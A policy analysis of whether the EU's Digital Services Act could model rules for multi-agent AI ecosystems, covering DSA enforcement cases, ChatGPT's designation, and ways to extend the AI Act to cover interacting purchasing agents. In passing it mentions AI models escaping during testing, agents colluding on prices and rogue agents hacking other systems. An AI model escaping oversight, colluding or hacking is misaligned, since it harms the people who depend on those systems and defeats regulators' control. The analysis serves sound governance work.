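The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to look for systemic risks every year and reduce the ones they find. Christoph calls its enforcement the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its powers. The DSA may also be a model for rules on agent ecosystems, because it covers how companies design a service and how people use it, whatever the technology behind it.

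### The yearly cycle

Under the DSA, the Commission designates a service as a very large online platform or search engine once it reaches an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company and end only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

Article 34 requires the company to assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do this before the duties begin, at least once a year afterwards, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, minors, gender-based violence, and people's physical and mental well-being. It must also consider "automated exploitation" of the service,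 which could include misuse by outsiders' agents.

Under Article 35, the company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it found, such as redesigning a feature or adapting an algorithm. Every year, the company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance (Article 37). The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify a different course. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it along with its risk assessment and its measures (Article 42). It can remove confidential details from the public version but must send the Commission the full version.

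Under Article 40, an outside researcher can apply to a Digital Services Coordinator (the national regulator for the DSA), which can require the company to provide data for a study of systemic risk. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

Companies also pay for their own supervision. The fee under Article 43 depends on the number of users and cannot exceed 0.05% of worldwide annual net income, so a company with a net income of €20 billion would pay at most €10 million. Read literally, the cap means that a company with no profit pays nothing, which could exempt loss-making AI developers.

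Article 36 applies in a crisis, when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public health or public security in a significant part of the EU. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, must first recommend action. The Commission can then order one or more companies to find out whether their services contribute to the threat, limit any contribution and report back. The order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. The companies choose the measures, although the Commission can make them reconsider one that isn't working.

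### Systemic risk without a test of capability

The AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The DSA has no such condition, so a crude algorithm that promotes dangerous toys to millions of people can create a systemic risk under that law.

This would make a large difference to the hospital that ran out of antibiotics. Suppose its purchasing agent had dealt with the wholesaler's and carrier's agents on a very large online marketplace that encouraged constant rebidding. The marketplace would have to assess the foreseeable effect on public health, even if every agent ran on an outdated model.

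The DSA's concept is also narrower because the risk must come from the designated company's own service, and the listed risks mainly concern people's rights, safety and health. If freight agents fell into the same cycle and delayed furniture deliveries across Europe, the loss would fit none of the categories well. A lawyer could argue that the list is not exhaustive, because Article 34 refers to "any systemic risks" before specifying what an assessment must include.

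### Three years of enforcement

The European Commission now supervises 28 services, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission's case list shows 15 proceedings against 11 companies by 24 July 2026, counting Meta's joint Facebook and Instagram cases once. Three of those proceedings had led to fines totalling €870 million, and there is no sign of a fourth since.

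| Case | Opened | Latest result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | About 24 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | About 19 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | About 28 months |
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | About 3.5 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months, still open |

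X's fine mainly concerned advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. Temu's was the first for failing to assess systemic risks, and AliExpress's was for failing both to assess and to mitigate them. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage model providers face under the AI Act. The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine because the law was new (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026), so later fines could be higher.

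The Commission has also accepted at least four sets of binding commitments: two from TikTok, one from AliExpress and one from Meta. Meta's commitments cover complaints and the reporting of illegal content, according to *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (EUbusiness, 2026). AliExpress made its commitments in June 2025, but the Commission still fined it 13 months later for problems they did not cover. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission also found that AliExpress's commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification.

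A fine starts another round of supervision, in which the company proposes a plan, the Board gives an opinion and the Commission decides. The Board thought parts of X's plan were inadequate, but the Commission accepted it after X clarified some points. In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promised reliable ways to measure progress and a risk analysis tailored to its platform. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. The assessment will be due nearly two and a half years after the Commission opened the case.

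### How good are the companies' assessments?

In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K thinks two cases show that the Commission now expects real evidence from companies. Temu had based its earlier risk assessment on general information about online shopping. Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 was "incomplete and arbitrary", in the Commission's preliminary view.

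Repeating the assessments has not reliably improved them. Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk stayed largely the same through its first four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest this finding. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a study of how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, found that platforms consolidated their first reports in the second round without learning much from them. It warns that enforcement may encourage companies to document compliance instead of redesigning their services.

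Outsiders have filled some of the gaps. Complaints from BEUC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to the case against Temu. Formal access to data has been slower to produce results. By the end of 2025, Germany's coordinator had received only eight applications from researchers, and the applicants had withdrawn six, PPC Land reports. In its second annual report on systemic risks, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) cites an article on the "shortcomings" of the first audits.

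The Board's report is the closest thing the DSA has to a view of the whole system. It draws on risk assessments for 25 services, along with audits, research and evidence from civil society. It lists illegal products and harm to minors among the recurring risks, and generative AI as something that can worsen them, for instance by producing realistic fake reviews in bulk. Article 35(2) requires the report to include best practices, but for the second year the Board described what companies do without recommending any of it.

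"Recurring" also has a limited meaning here. The Board can see that ten marketplaces have the same problem with counterfeit goods. But a shortage caused by agents on three services together might not appear in any of the companies' reports, because each company would describe only its own service.

### ChatGPT and the agents inside it

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI assistant to be designated in its own right. The Commission had earlier suggested that large models could fall under the DSA if a designated service integrated them, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. Grok, the chatbot on X, came under scrutiny this way in January 2026, when the Commission began investigating it and X's recommender systems.

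ChatGPT's stricter duties under the Digital Services Act start around the end of December 2026. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of the search function, who are only part of ChatGPT's total. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function may be a "related system", in which case OpenAI must also assess its risks.

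The same argument could extend to agents that OpenAI offers through ChatGPT. If an agent searches for a medicine and then buys it, the search is clearly part of the designated service, and the purchase is arguably a use of that service. OpenAI would have a better case for leaving out an agent that only rearranges a user's calendar.

If 1% of ChatGPT's search users, about 1.6 million people, told a shopping agent to keep their medicine cabinets full, a false report of a fever-medicine shortage could make the agents buy up the stock in a morning. OpenAI would have to consider this risk to public health if it was foreseeable, and might have to do so before launching the agent. It could not dismiss the risk just because a much weaker model would have bought the medicine too.

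A designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act does not cover every agent that runs on an OpenAI model. A start-up's purchasing agent that uses the model through a separate connection is not part of ChatGPT, so OpenAI's risk assessment for ChatGPT would not have to cover it. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises AI systems inside designated services, but that does not make the start-up's agent part of ChatGPT.

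### Transferring the rules, element by element

| DSA element | Possible version for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Designation by monthly users | Designation by how many organisations depend on a service | Dependence is harder to measure |
| Risk assessment | The operator studies how different companies' agents behave on its service | It cannot see what they do elsewhere |
| Mitigation | Limits on repeated requests, a minimum life for offers, a way to pause trading | A pause can itself stop essential deliveries |
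| Independent audit | Joint tests of agents from several developers | The auditor needs access to other companies' agents |
| Researchers' access | Records of interactions with company names removed | Prices and order patterns may still identify companies |
| Public reports | Findings on shared weaknesses and their remedies | Details could help an attacker |
| Supervisory fee | A charge based on business use | A profit-based cap would exempt loss-making operators |
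| Crisis order | One decision that slows several services together | It reaches only designated services |

The first choice is what to designate. Designating a model would largely duplicate the AI Act, and lab A would still not know how its customers' products interact. A protocol is an even worse candidate because no company operates it. The foundation that hosts Agent2Agent can change the protocol's next version but cannot slow messages between a hospital and a wholesaler.

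A marketplace on which different companies' agents trade is the best fit, since its operator admits the agents, sets the rules and sees the transactions. A marketplace or gateway for tools also fits if agents' requests pass through it. If it only lists tools and agents connect to them directly, its operator can remove a dangerous tool but cannot see how agents use the tools. A widely used tool should qualify separately. The company behind the hospital's pricing tool, for example, could stop counting repeated enquiries as demand, whichever agents made them.

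The second choice is what to count. Counting customers would record only one for the hospital's agent, even though thousands of patients may depend on it. Counting agents would be easy to distort, because a company can start 10,000 copies in the morning and delete them by evening. Counting requests would be no better, because when Anthropic's agents flooded a shared computer system with repeated requests, the total measured the congestion but was a poor guide to the system's importance.

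Counting the organisations that depend on a service, and assessing how quickly they could replace it, would be closer to how EU financial supervisors identify critical suppliers. It would also give companies more to dispute, and even the DSA's simple threshold has led to lawsuits. Zalando, an online fashion shop, has 74.5 million monthly retail users in the Commission's list but only 26.8 million for content from third parties. In September 2025 it lost its challenge to its designation, and it has appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

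### A possible designation rule

A rule for agents might read as follows:

*The Commission shall designate a service that AI agents use to deal with one another, or to obtain data or actions, if its operator can change or suspend it and one of these conditions has held on average for six months:*

1. *Agents acting for at least 1,000 unrelated organisations in the EU use the service each month.*
2. *Organisations responsible for at least 10% of EU supply in an essential sector rely on the service for automated decisions and could not replace it within a day.*

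The figures are illustrative, although the 10% matches the share of the population that the DSA uses. Counting unrelated organisations would prevent a company from crossing the first threshold by running more copies of its own agent. The second condition would cover specialised services that few companies use but many people need.

It would cover the pricing tool if, for example, only 300 organisations used it but they bought 15% of the EU's hospital medicines and had no backup. The pricing company, which has no duties under the AI Act, would have to assess what happens when many agents react to a price change. An auditor could send the tool repeated enquiries and see whether the price moved without any real orders.

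The same cycle could begin without a shared tool. The hospital's, wholesaler's and carrier's agents could deal directly with each other through Agent2Agent, each working out prices with its own software. The wholesaler's agent could change its price after a cancellation, leading the hospital's agent to cancel again. The rule would not cover this case, even with lower thresholds, because there is no intermediary service whose operator could be designated.

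A public body would have to assess that kind of risk. It could collect records from companies in an essential sector, test their agents together and publish the results, much as the Board publishes its annual report. The AI Office and the scientific panel have the most relevant expertise, but the designation rule would give them no right to data from the hospital, the wholesaler or the carrier. Such companies would have to volunteer or be placed under a separate duty to cooperate.

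### Is the template worth adopting?

The case for adopting it is that operators of important shared services would have to examine interaction risks that the AI Act leaves out, including risks from weak models and ordinary software. They would also have to write down what they foresaw. The Commission based its AliExpress decision partly on the company's own risk reports for 2023 and 2024, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. If a pricing company reported repeated enquiries as a risk one year, it could hardly claim the next year that a resulting shortage was unforeseeable. Fees could also pay for the specialists the AI Office lacks.

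Critics can reply that companies have little reason to look hard for risks that would be expensive to fix, and Meta's four reports on scams support that view. Independent audits and outside research help, but an auditor who checks only the operator's service will miss the same outside connections that the operator missed. For agents, the supervisor would do better to set some of the tests itself, such as a sudden price change or the loss of a shared tool, and require every operator to run them. This would prevent operators from choosing only scenarios that suit them and let the supervisor compare the results.

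The Act's slowness is another serious objection. The three fines took between 19 and 28 months, while purchasing agents can buy a warehouse's entire stock within hours. Even the designation of ChatGPT came about ten months after OpenAI announced 120 million users in the EU. However, the duty to assess risks applies long before any fine, and the Commission can move quickly when it threatens interim measures, as it did against TikTok on 22 April 2024. That threat worked because one company could switch off the disputed features of TikTok Lite, and by 24 April TikTok had decided to suspend them.

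The crisis mechanism could reach several operators at once, which suits a failing supply chain better. But a shortage at one hospital would not meet the definition of a crisis, and the Commission can act only after the Board recommends it. The Commission's case list, which runs to July 2026, shows no crisis decision, so nobody knows how fast the procedure would be. Agent operators would need safeguards that start automatically, such as a limit on how often an agent can cancel the same order, and the supervisor would check them in advance.

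The objection that the DSA assumes one controlling company is harder to answer, though the DSA does have some tools for shared problems. Under Article 45, when a significant systemic risk affects several platforms, the Commission can invite them, along with other companies and authorities, to draw up a voluntary code. In the scam case, the Commission also suggested that Meta exchange warnings about suspicious content with trusted third parties, including banks. A marketplace for agents could likewise warn a wholesaler that its orders were circular. But the DSA does not oblige a bank to act on Meta's warning, and a wholesaler that had never joined a designated service could ignore the marketplace's warning.

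## How far could the Act be extended without a new law?

The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act without a new law, and can influence how companies apply others. A rule designating shared tools and marketplaces, as the Digital Services Act does for platforms, would need one.

### The treaty limit and the veto

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, a law can let the Commission amend or supplement that law's "non-essential elements" through delegated acts. Only the legislators, normally the European Parliament and the Council, can decide the essential elements. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of each power it delegates.

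The treaty does not define "essential", but the Court of Justice has given some guidance. In 2012 it annulled rules on sea border patrols that the Council had adopted under an older form of delegated power. The rules gave border guards powers over people, and the Court held that this required political choices reserved for the legislature. Deciding which companies have duties under the AI Act, and what officials can demand from them, looks like a choice of the same kind.

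Article 97 lists every power to adopt delegated acts. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the list leaves out the definitions in Article 3 and the AI Office's powers in Articles 75 and 88 to 93. Most of the listed powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire. Either institution can also revoke them at any time.

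The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. It then notifies Parliament and the Council, and the act can take effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Parliament and the Council can block the act but not amend it, so the Commission controls the wording.

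The dates below are estimates that assume work starts in January 2027.

| Route | What it could change for agents | What it could not do | Who decides | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and benchmarks, Article 51(3) | Add tests of how models act with other agents | Reach tool makers | Commission, subject to veto | Late 2027 |
| Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | Count the organisations whose agents depend on a model | Designate anything except a model | Commission, subject to veto | Late 2027 |
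| Model documentation, Article 53(6) | Make labs disclose how models behave with other agents | Give the AI Office customers' logs | Commission, subject to veto | Late 2027 |
| High-risk uses, Article 7 | Apply the strictest product duties to agents in particular uses | Add a new area, or cover software that isn't AI | Commission, subject to veto | December 2027, more likely 2028 |
| Guidelines, Article 96 | Explain which interactions providers should foresee and report | Create duties or bind courts | Commission, with the AI Board involved | Early 2027 |
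| Code of Practice, Article 56 | Set minimum interaction tests for model providers | Cover companies that make no model | AI Office and participants draft it, Commission assesses it | Late 2027 |
| Harmonised standards, Article 40 | Establish common identifiers, logs and joint tests | Force companies to use them | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | 2029 or later |
| Reviews, Article 112 | Recommend new areas or powers | Change the law | Commission reports, Parliament and Council legislate | Main reports due August 2028 |

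### Changing the rules on models

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the computation threshold, and to supplement the benchmarks for high-impact capabilities, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission could add a benchmark for how well models negotiate or collude with other agents. A model that matched the most advanced models on this benchmark might then qualify as posing systemic risk, even if its developer had used relatively little computation to train it.

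Lowering the threshold would achieve less. If the carrier's open-weight model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, a threshold of 10^24 would bring it into the stricter category, but the antibiotic shortage would still be unlikely to meet the definition of systemic risk. The lower threshold would also cover many other models well behind the frontier.

Under Article 52(4), the Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating individual models. The current criteria include the number of users a model has, but not how easily they could switch to another. A new criterion could count the unrelated organisations whose agents depend on the model and have no backup. If 600 of the 1,000 agents in a market ran on lab A's model, the Commission could take that into account, but it could not do the same for the pricing tool that 800 of them used, because the criteria apply only to models.

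Article 53(6) gets less attention but may be more useful. It lets the Commission use delegated acts to amend Annexes XI and XII, which set out what model providers must document for the authorities and for downstream providers. An amendment could require lab A to describe how its model behaves when a counterpart keeps changing its offer, or to state that it has not tested this. Nugteren recommends similar disclosures but expects them to come through existing channels such as guidance and standards, whereas a delegated act would make them binding.

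The start-up could then learn of a weakness before it built the hospital's agent. But open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this documentation. Obtaining a list of lab A's customers under Article 53(6) would also be difficult, because the article concerns documentation of the model itself.

### Could the Commission make autonomous agents high-risk?

Nugteren reports that The Future Society sees a case for updating Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, because agents act autonomously, use tools and coordinate with each other. She also describes the "Risk Jump" proposed by Yousefi and colleagues, which would automatically classify a sufficiently autonomous system as high-risk, even in a field that Annex III does not list. Nugteren thinks the Commission should seriously consider the principle when it uses its power under Article 7. She would refine it by asking whether an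 agent can start actions on its own and how sensitive its tools are.

The Commission could not adopt the full Risk Jump under Article 7. That article lets the Commission add or modify uses only within Annex III's eight existing areas, and autonomy describes a system, not what the system is used for. An agent that books restaurants could be extremely autonomous without falling into any of the areas. Parliament and the Council would have to add a new area or change the classification rules in Article 6.

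A narrower entry has a better chance. It might cover "AI systems intended to order, cancel or allocate essential medicines for healthcare providers without human approval of each decision". Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for judging the risk but doesn't weight them or set a threshold.

| Criterion in Article 7(2) | The hospital's purchasing agent | Effect on the case for listing |
|---|---|---|
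| (a) Purpose | Buys medicines that patients need | Supports it |
| (b) Extent of use, now or likely | Few companies connect their agents by design, but the means are widely available | Weak support |
| (c) Data | Mostly prices and stock levels, not patient records | Weakens it |
| (d) Autonomy and human override | Cancels orders faster than staff can read the logs | Strongly supports it |
| (e) Past harm or significant concerns | Laboratory experiments, but little evidence from real use | Weak support |
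| (f) Scale of possible harm | One shortage can affect many patients | Supports it |
| (g) Dependence on the outcome | Patients cannot opt out of the hospital's supply chain | Supports it |
| (h) Vulnerability | The people affected are already ill | Supports it |
| (i) Reversibility | Staff can reorder a drug but cannot undo organ damage | Supports it |
| (j) Benefits | Cheaper and faster purchasing | Weakens it |
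| (k) Protection under other EU law | Medicines law requires continuous supply, but has no specific tests for purchasing agents | Mixed |

The Commission must also find that the risk is at least as great as that of systems already on the list. One type of listed system prioritizes emergency calls for ambulances, where a mistake can kill within minutes. A hospital usually has some stock of a drug, so a mistake by an AI agent that purchases drugs may take days to hurt anyone. But the Commission could argue that a single purchasing fault can affect every patient who needs the drug.

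Under criterion (e), reports of harm would strengthen the case for listing these agents as high-risk, but their providers must report serious incidents only if the agents are already high-risk. Article 7 also allows "other reports" as evidence, so the Commission could use research, complaints from hospitals or an opinion from the scientific panel.

### The choice of area also decides the supervisor

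The Commission would need to choose an area for the new entry. Area 5 covers access to essential services, and it is not limited to decisions about eligibility, because it already includes systems that dispatch ambulances. This weakens an objection that a provider could raise, that a purchasing agent orders supplies and does not decide which patients get treatment.

Area 2, critical infrastructure, may be a better fit. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 EU directive on critical organisations, which covers healthcare providers and licensed medicine wholesalers. The area's current entry uses the term "safety component". The amended Article 6 excludes systems used only for efficiency or automation from that term, so the new entry would have to avoid it.

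This choice would change who supervises the agents, because the same-provider rule, which puts lab B's sales agent under the AI Office, does not apply to systems in area 2. If the entry also covered agents that sell and deliver essential medicines, national authorities would supervise all three agents in the hospital case. They would need to cooperate if the providers were in different countries, but they would no longer share responsibility for the agents with the AI Office.

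The drawback is that providers register area 2 systems nationally, not in the EU database, so the AI Office would find it harder to count such agents. An entry in area 5 would put the agents in the EU database but leave their supervision divided.

### What the new entry would fix

The start-up would take on the high-risk duties, including testing for repeated cancellations and reporting the patient's injury. It might well catch the cycle before selling its agent. National authorities could open a joint investigation if the risk affected at least two countries.

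Some gaps would remain:

- The pricing company would still not have to examine how its tool affects the whole market, and nobody would have to test it together with the three agents.
- A wholesaler that used simple pricing software without AI would be outside the rules, even if the software kept the cycle going.
- Most agents already on the market before 2 December 2027 would stay exempt until their design changed significantly.

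Providers could also claim the Article 6(3) exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The Commission can delete that exemption by delegated act, but it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is necessary. The entry would cover only medicines, so if agents caused a shortage of baby food, the Commission would have to add another entry, and would first have to find an area that covered food.

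### Guidelines and the Code of Practice

Guidelines under Article 96 are the quickest route, and the Commission can update them on its own initiative. They could describe the interactions that providers should treat as foreseeable, and explain when an agent with memory has changed enough to need a new assessment. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission would need good reasons to depart from them in a particular case, which makes them more useful to companies than an informal opinion.

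Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) lists the guidance the Commission planned for 2026, including guidance on high-risk classification, the high-risk requirements and serious incidents. Companies and researchers had also asked for more clarity on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. Guidance on those exemptions could address the doubts, reported by Euronews, about models that escape during testing. But the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines and published only a draft in May.

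The AI Office can start a revision of the Code of Practice at any time. The first Code took about nine months from the opening meeting to publication. A new version could add interaction tests, set a minimum standard for safeguards in agent ecosystems and explain how two signatories should investigate an incident together. It could not go beyond model providers' duties under Articles 53 and 55, so it would still not cover the start-up or the pricing company. Labs could also refuse to sign a stricter version.

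Article 56(9) gives the Commission some leverage over such labs. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can adopt common rules on the same duties through an implementing act, after a vote by a committee of member states. These rules would apply to every model provider. The Commission has already found the current Code adequate, so it would need to explain what had changed. The spread of agents and the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic would be plausible reasons. However, an implementing act could not widen the definition of systemic risk either.

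### Standards and voluntary codes

Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Nugteren wants European standards bodies to support common agent identifiers, authentication and logs that work across providers. She would also use standards to develop tests in which several providers' agents interact, but only after practical pilots.

Standards are slow to develop, however. The Commission requested the first standards for high-risk AI in 2023, and the standards bodies aimed to finish them in late 2026. If a standard isn't delivered on time, Article 41 lets the Commission set common specifications itself. A company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

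The July 2026 amendments may also have removed the Commission's express duty to request standards for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke notes that it is unclear whether the legislators replaced one subparagraph of Article 40(2) or the whole paragraph. If they replaced the whole paragraph, the duty is gone, although Article 40(1) still gives such standards legal effect.

The amendments put the term "Agentic AI" into the Act, but only in Annex XIV, a list of codes that specify which kinds of AI a certification body can assess. The amendments don't define agents or add duties for them.

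Under Article 95, the AI Office and member states can encourage voluntary codes of conduct that apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. Deployers can help write these codes, so the hospital, the wholesaler, the carrier and their suppliers could all take part. They might agree that no agent may cancel an order for an essential medicine until it has secured a replacement. The pricing company could also join, but the code could not require it to.

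### The review dates

Article 112 requires the Commission to check regularly whether the Act needs to change:

- **Every year:** whether to amend Annex III or the list of prohibited practices.
- **By 2 August 2028:** whether Annex III needs new areas, and whether changes could make supervision more effective.
- **By the same date:** how well the AI Office works, whether it has "sufficient powers and competences", and whether it needs stronger enforcement powers or more resources.
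- **By 2 August 2029:** how the Act is working as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.
- **By 2 August 2031:** how the authorities have enforced the Act.

The AI Office must also develop a method for judging which new systems belong in Annex III. It could include interaction between agents in that method without waiting for the 2028 reports.

The review of the AI Office's powers is the most relevant to agent ecosystems, but it will come only eight months after the first high-risk rules start. The Commission will have little experience of those rules by then, and probably few incident reports. Article 112(10) requires the Commission to propose amendments whenever necessary, so it does not have to wait for a scheduled review.

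### What needs legislation

Three changes would need a new law from Parliament and the Council. The first is to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Removing the link to high-impact capabilities would extend the definition to failures between ordinary agents, but it would also increase the duties of every provider whose model poses systemic risk. The Commission has no delegated power to amend Article 3, and Article 290 TFEU would probably prevent the legislators from granting one for such a central definition.

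Giving the AI Office powers over companies that make tools or operate protocols would also require a new law, because guidelines cannot create such powers. The law would need to define who counts as a protocol's operator, since no company runs Agent2Agent as a service. Without a new law, a standard could still recommend safer features to the foundation that hosts Agent2Agent.

Replacing the same-provider rule in Article 75 would also need a new law. An entry in Annex III could move supervision of certain agents to national authorities, as in the medicines example, but it could not give the AI Office supervision of every agent involved in a cross-border failure.

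Legislation can be faster than the alternatives. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. According to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), the Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The final text followed in July. The process took less time than a harmonised standard normally does, but the approaching August deadline for the high-risk rules put pressure on the negotiators, and the original Act took more than three years.

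### Who favours which route?

Only one of Nugteren's nine recommendations involves adding agents to Annex III. The others rely mainly on guidance, standards and more expertise in the AI Office. She argues that agent ecosystems may become harder to govern once companies depend on them, and that the delay to the high-risk rules gives regulators time to prepare. She also thinks competition law is better suited to some risks, such as price-fixing between agents.

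Nugteren wrote the brief as a fellow at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, but it does not represent the institute's views. She also works on Microsoft's responsible AI team. Guidance and standards would probably burden Microsoft less than a new law, but her proposals on Annex III and mandatory testing could add to its duties. The main weakness of her approach is that guidance on high-risk duties would not cover agents outside Annex III.

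The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, a summary of its proposals on multi-agent governance, does not choose between these legal routes. The standard agent identifiers and joint evaluations it proposes could begin under Articles 40 and 56, while a compulsory registry or containment system covering many companies would need legislation. The memo also suggests using procurement rules, which could help sooner. For example, a public hospital could refuse to buy a purchasing agent that had not passed a test for repeated cancellations. But a small hospital may lack the expertise to write such a test, and other buyers would not have to require one.

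The European technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, wants legislators to amend and add to the Act. It argues that agents need continuous control because they keep operating, learning and changing after release (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025). The Act already requires continuing risk management for high-risk systems, so the case for a new law is strongest for agents that are not classed as high-risk and for failures that no single provider controls.

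In its response to the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's review of EU digital law, the industry group CCIA Europe (2026) argued that digital laws overlap. It asked for proportionate implementation of the AI Act, a moratorium on new regulation, and impact assessments for changes that legislators make late in negotiations. The request for impact assessments is reasonable, because a badly drafted duty for tool makers could cover thousands of harmless services. But a moratorium would leave the pricing company outside supervision even after a serious accident.

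Meta (2026) called regulation "a primary cause" of Europe's digital decline. It said Europe's share of the global market value of technology, media and telecoms companies had fallen from 30% in 2000 to 7%. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it can't explain most of that fall. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of regulation from other possible causes, such as differences in investment.

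Governments that want lighter rules may still accept a targeted amendment if the harm is visible and no other law covers it. Governments raised different concerns in comments that the Council of the EU collected on the Omnibus. Ireland asked for consultation if banks could not meet a proposed August 2027 deadline. Slovenia supported Spain's efforts to ban the generation of malicious content, but warned against duplicating existing laws. The Omnibus later postponed the high-risk duties but also added new bans.

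### The Commission's plans since summer 2026

Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. In October she argued that the AI Act covers "the whole life cycle" of the most capable models, according to The News International. Her argument does not address harm that arises from interactions between several companies' products.

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, names "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" as a danger alongside Russian attacks, wildfires and rising energy prices. But the Commission's general approach is to simplify laws, launch a limited number of initiatives and finish work on existing proposals. Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026) likewise describes an agenda focused on competitiveness, economic security and cutting regulation.

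On the same day, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen announced that she intends to continue a "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation (European Commission, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*). There has been no known Commission proposal to extend the Act to agent ecosystems since the summer.

The Digital Fitness Check could still be an opportunity to propose new duties. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check* (2026) describes it as the second step in simplifying EU digital law, after the Omnibus, and reports that it will examine how the laws interact and whether their legal concepts are consistent. The review could show that financial supervisors can oversee a critical tool used by banks while nobody has similar powers over one used by hospitals.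 But the Commission launched it to simplify the rules, so any proposal to add duties would face pressure to reduce them instead.
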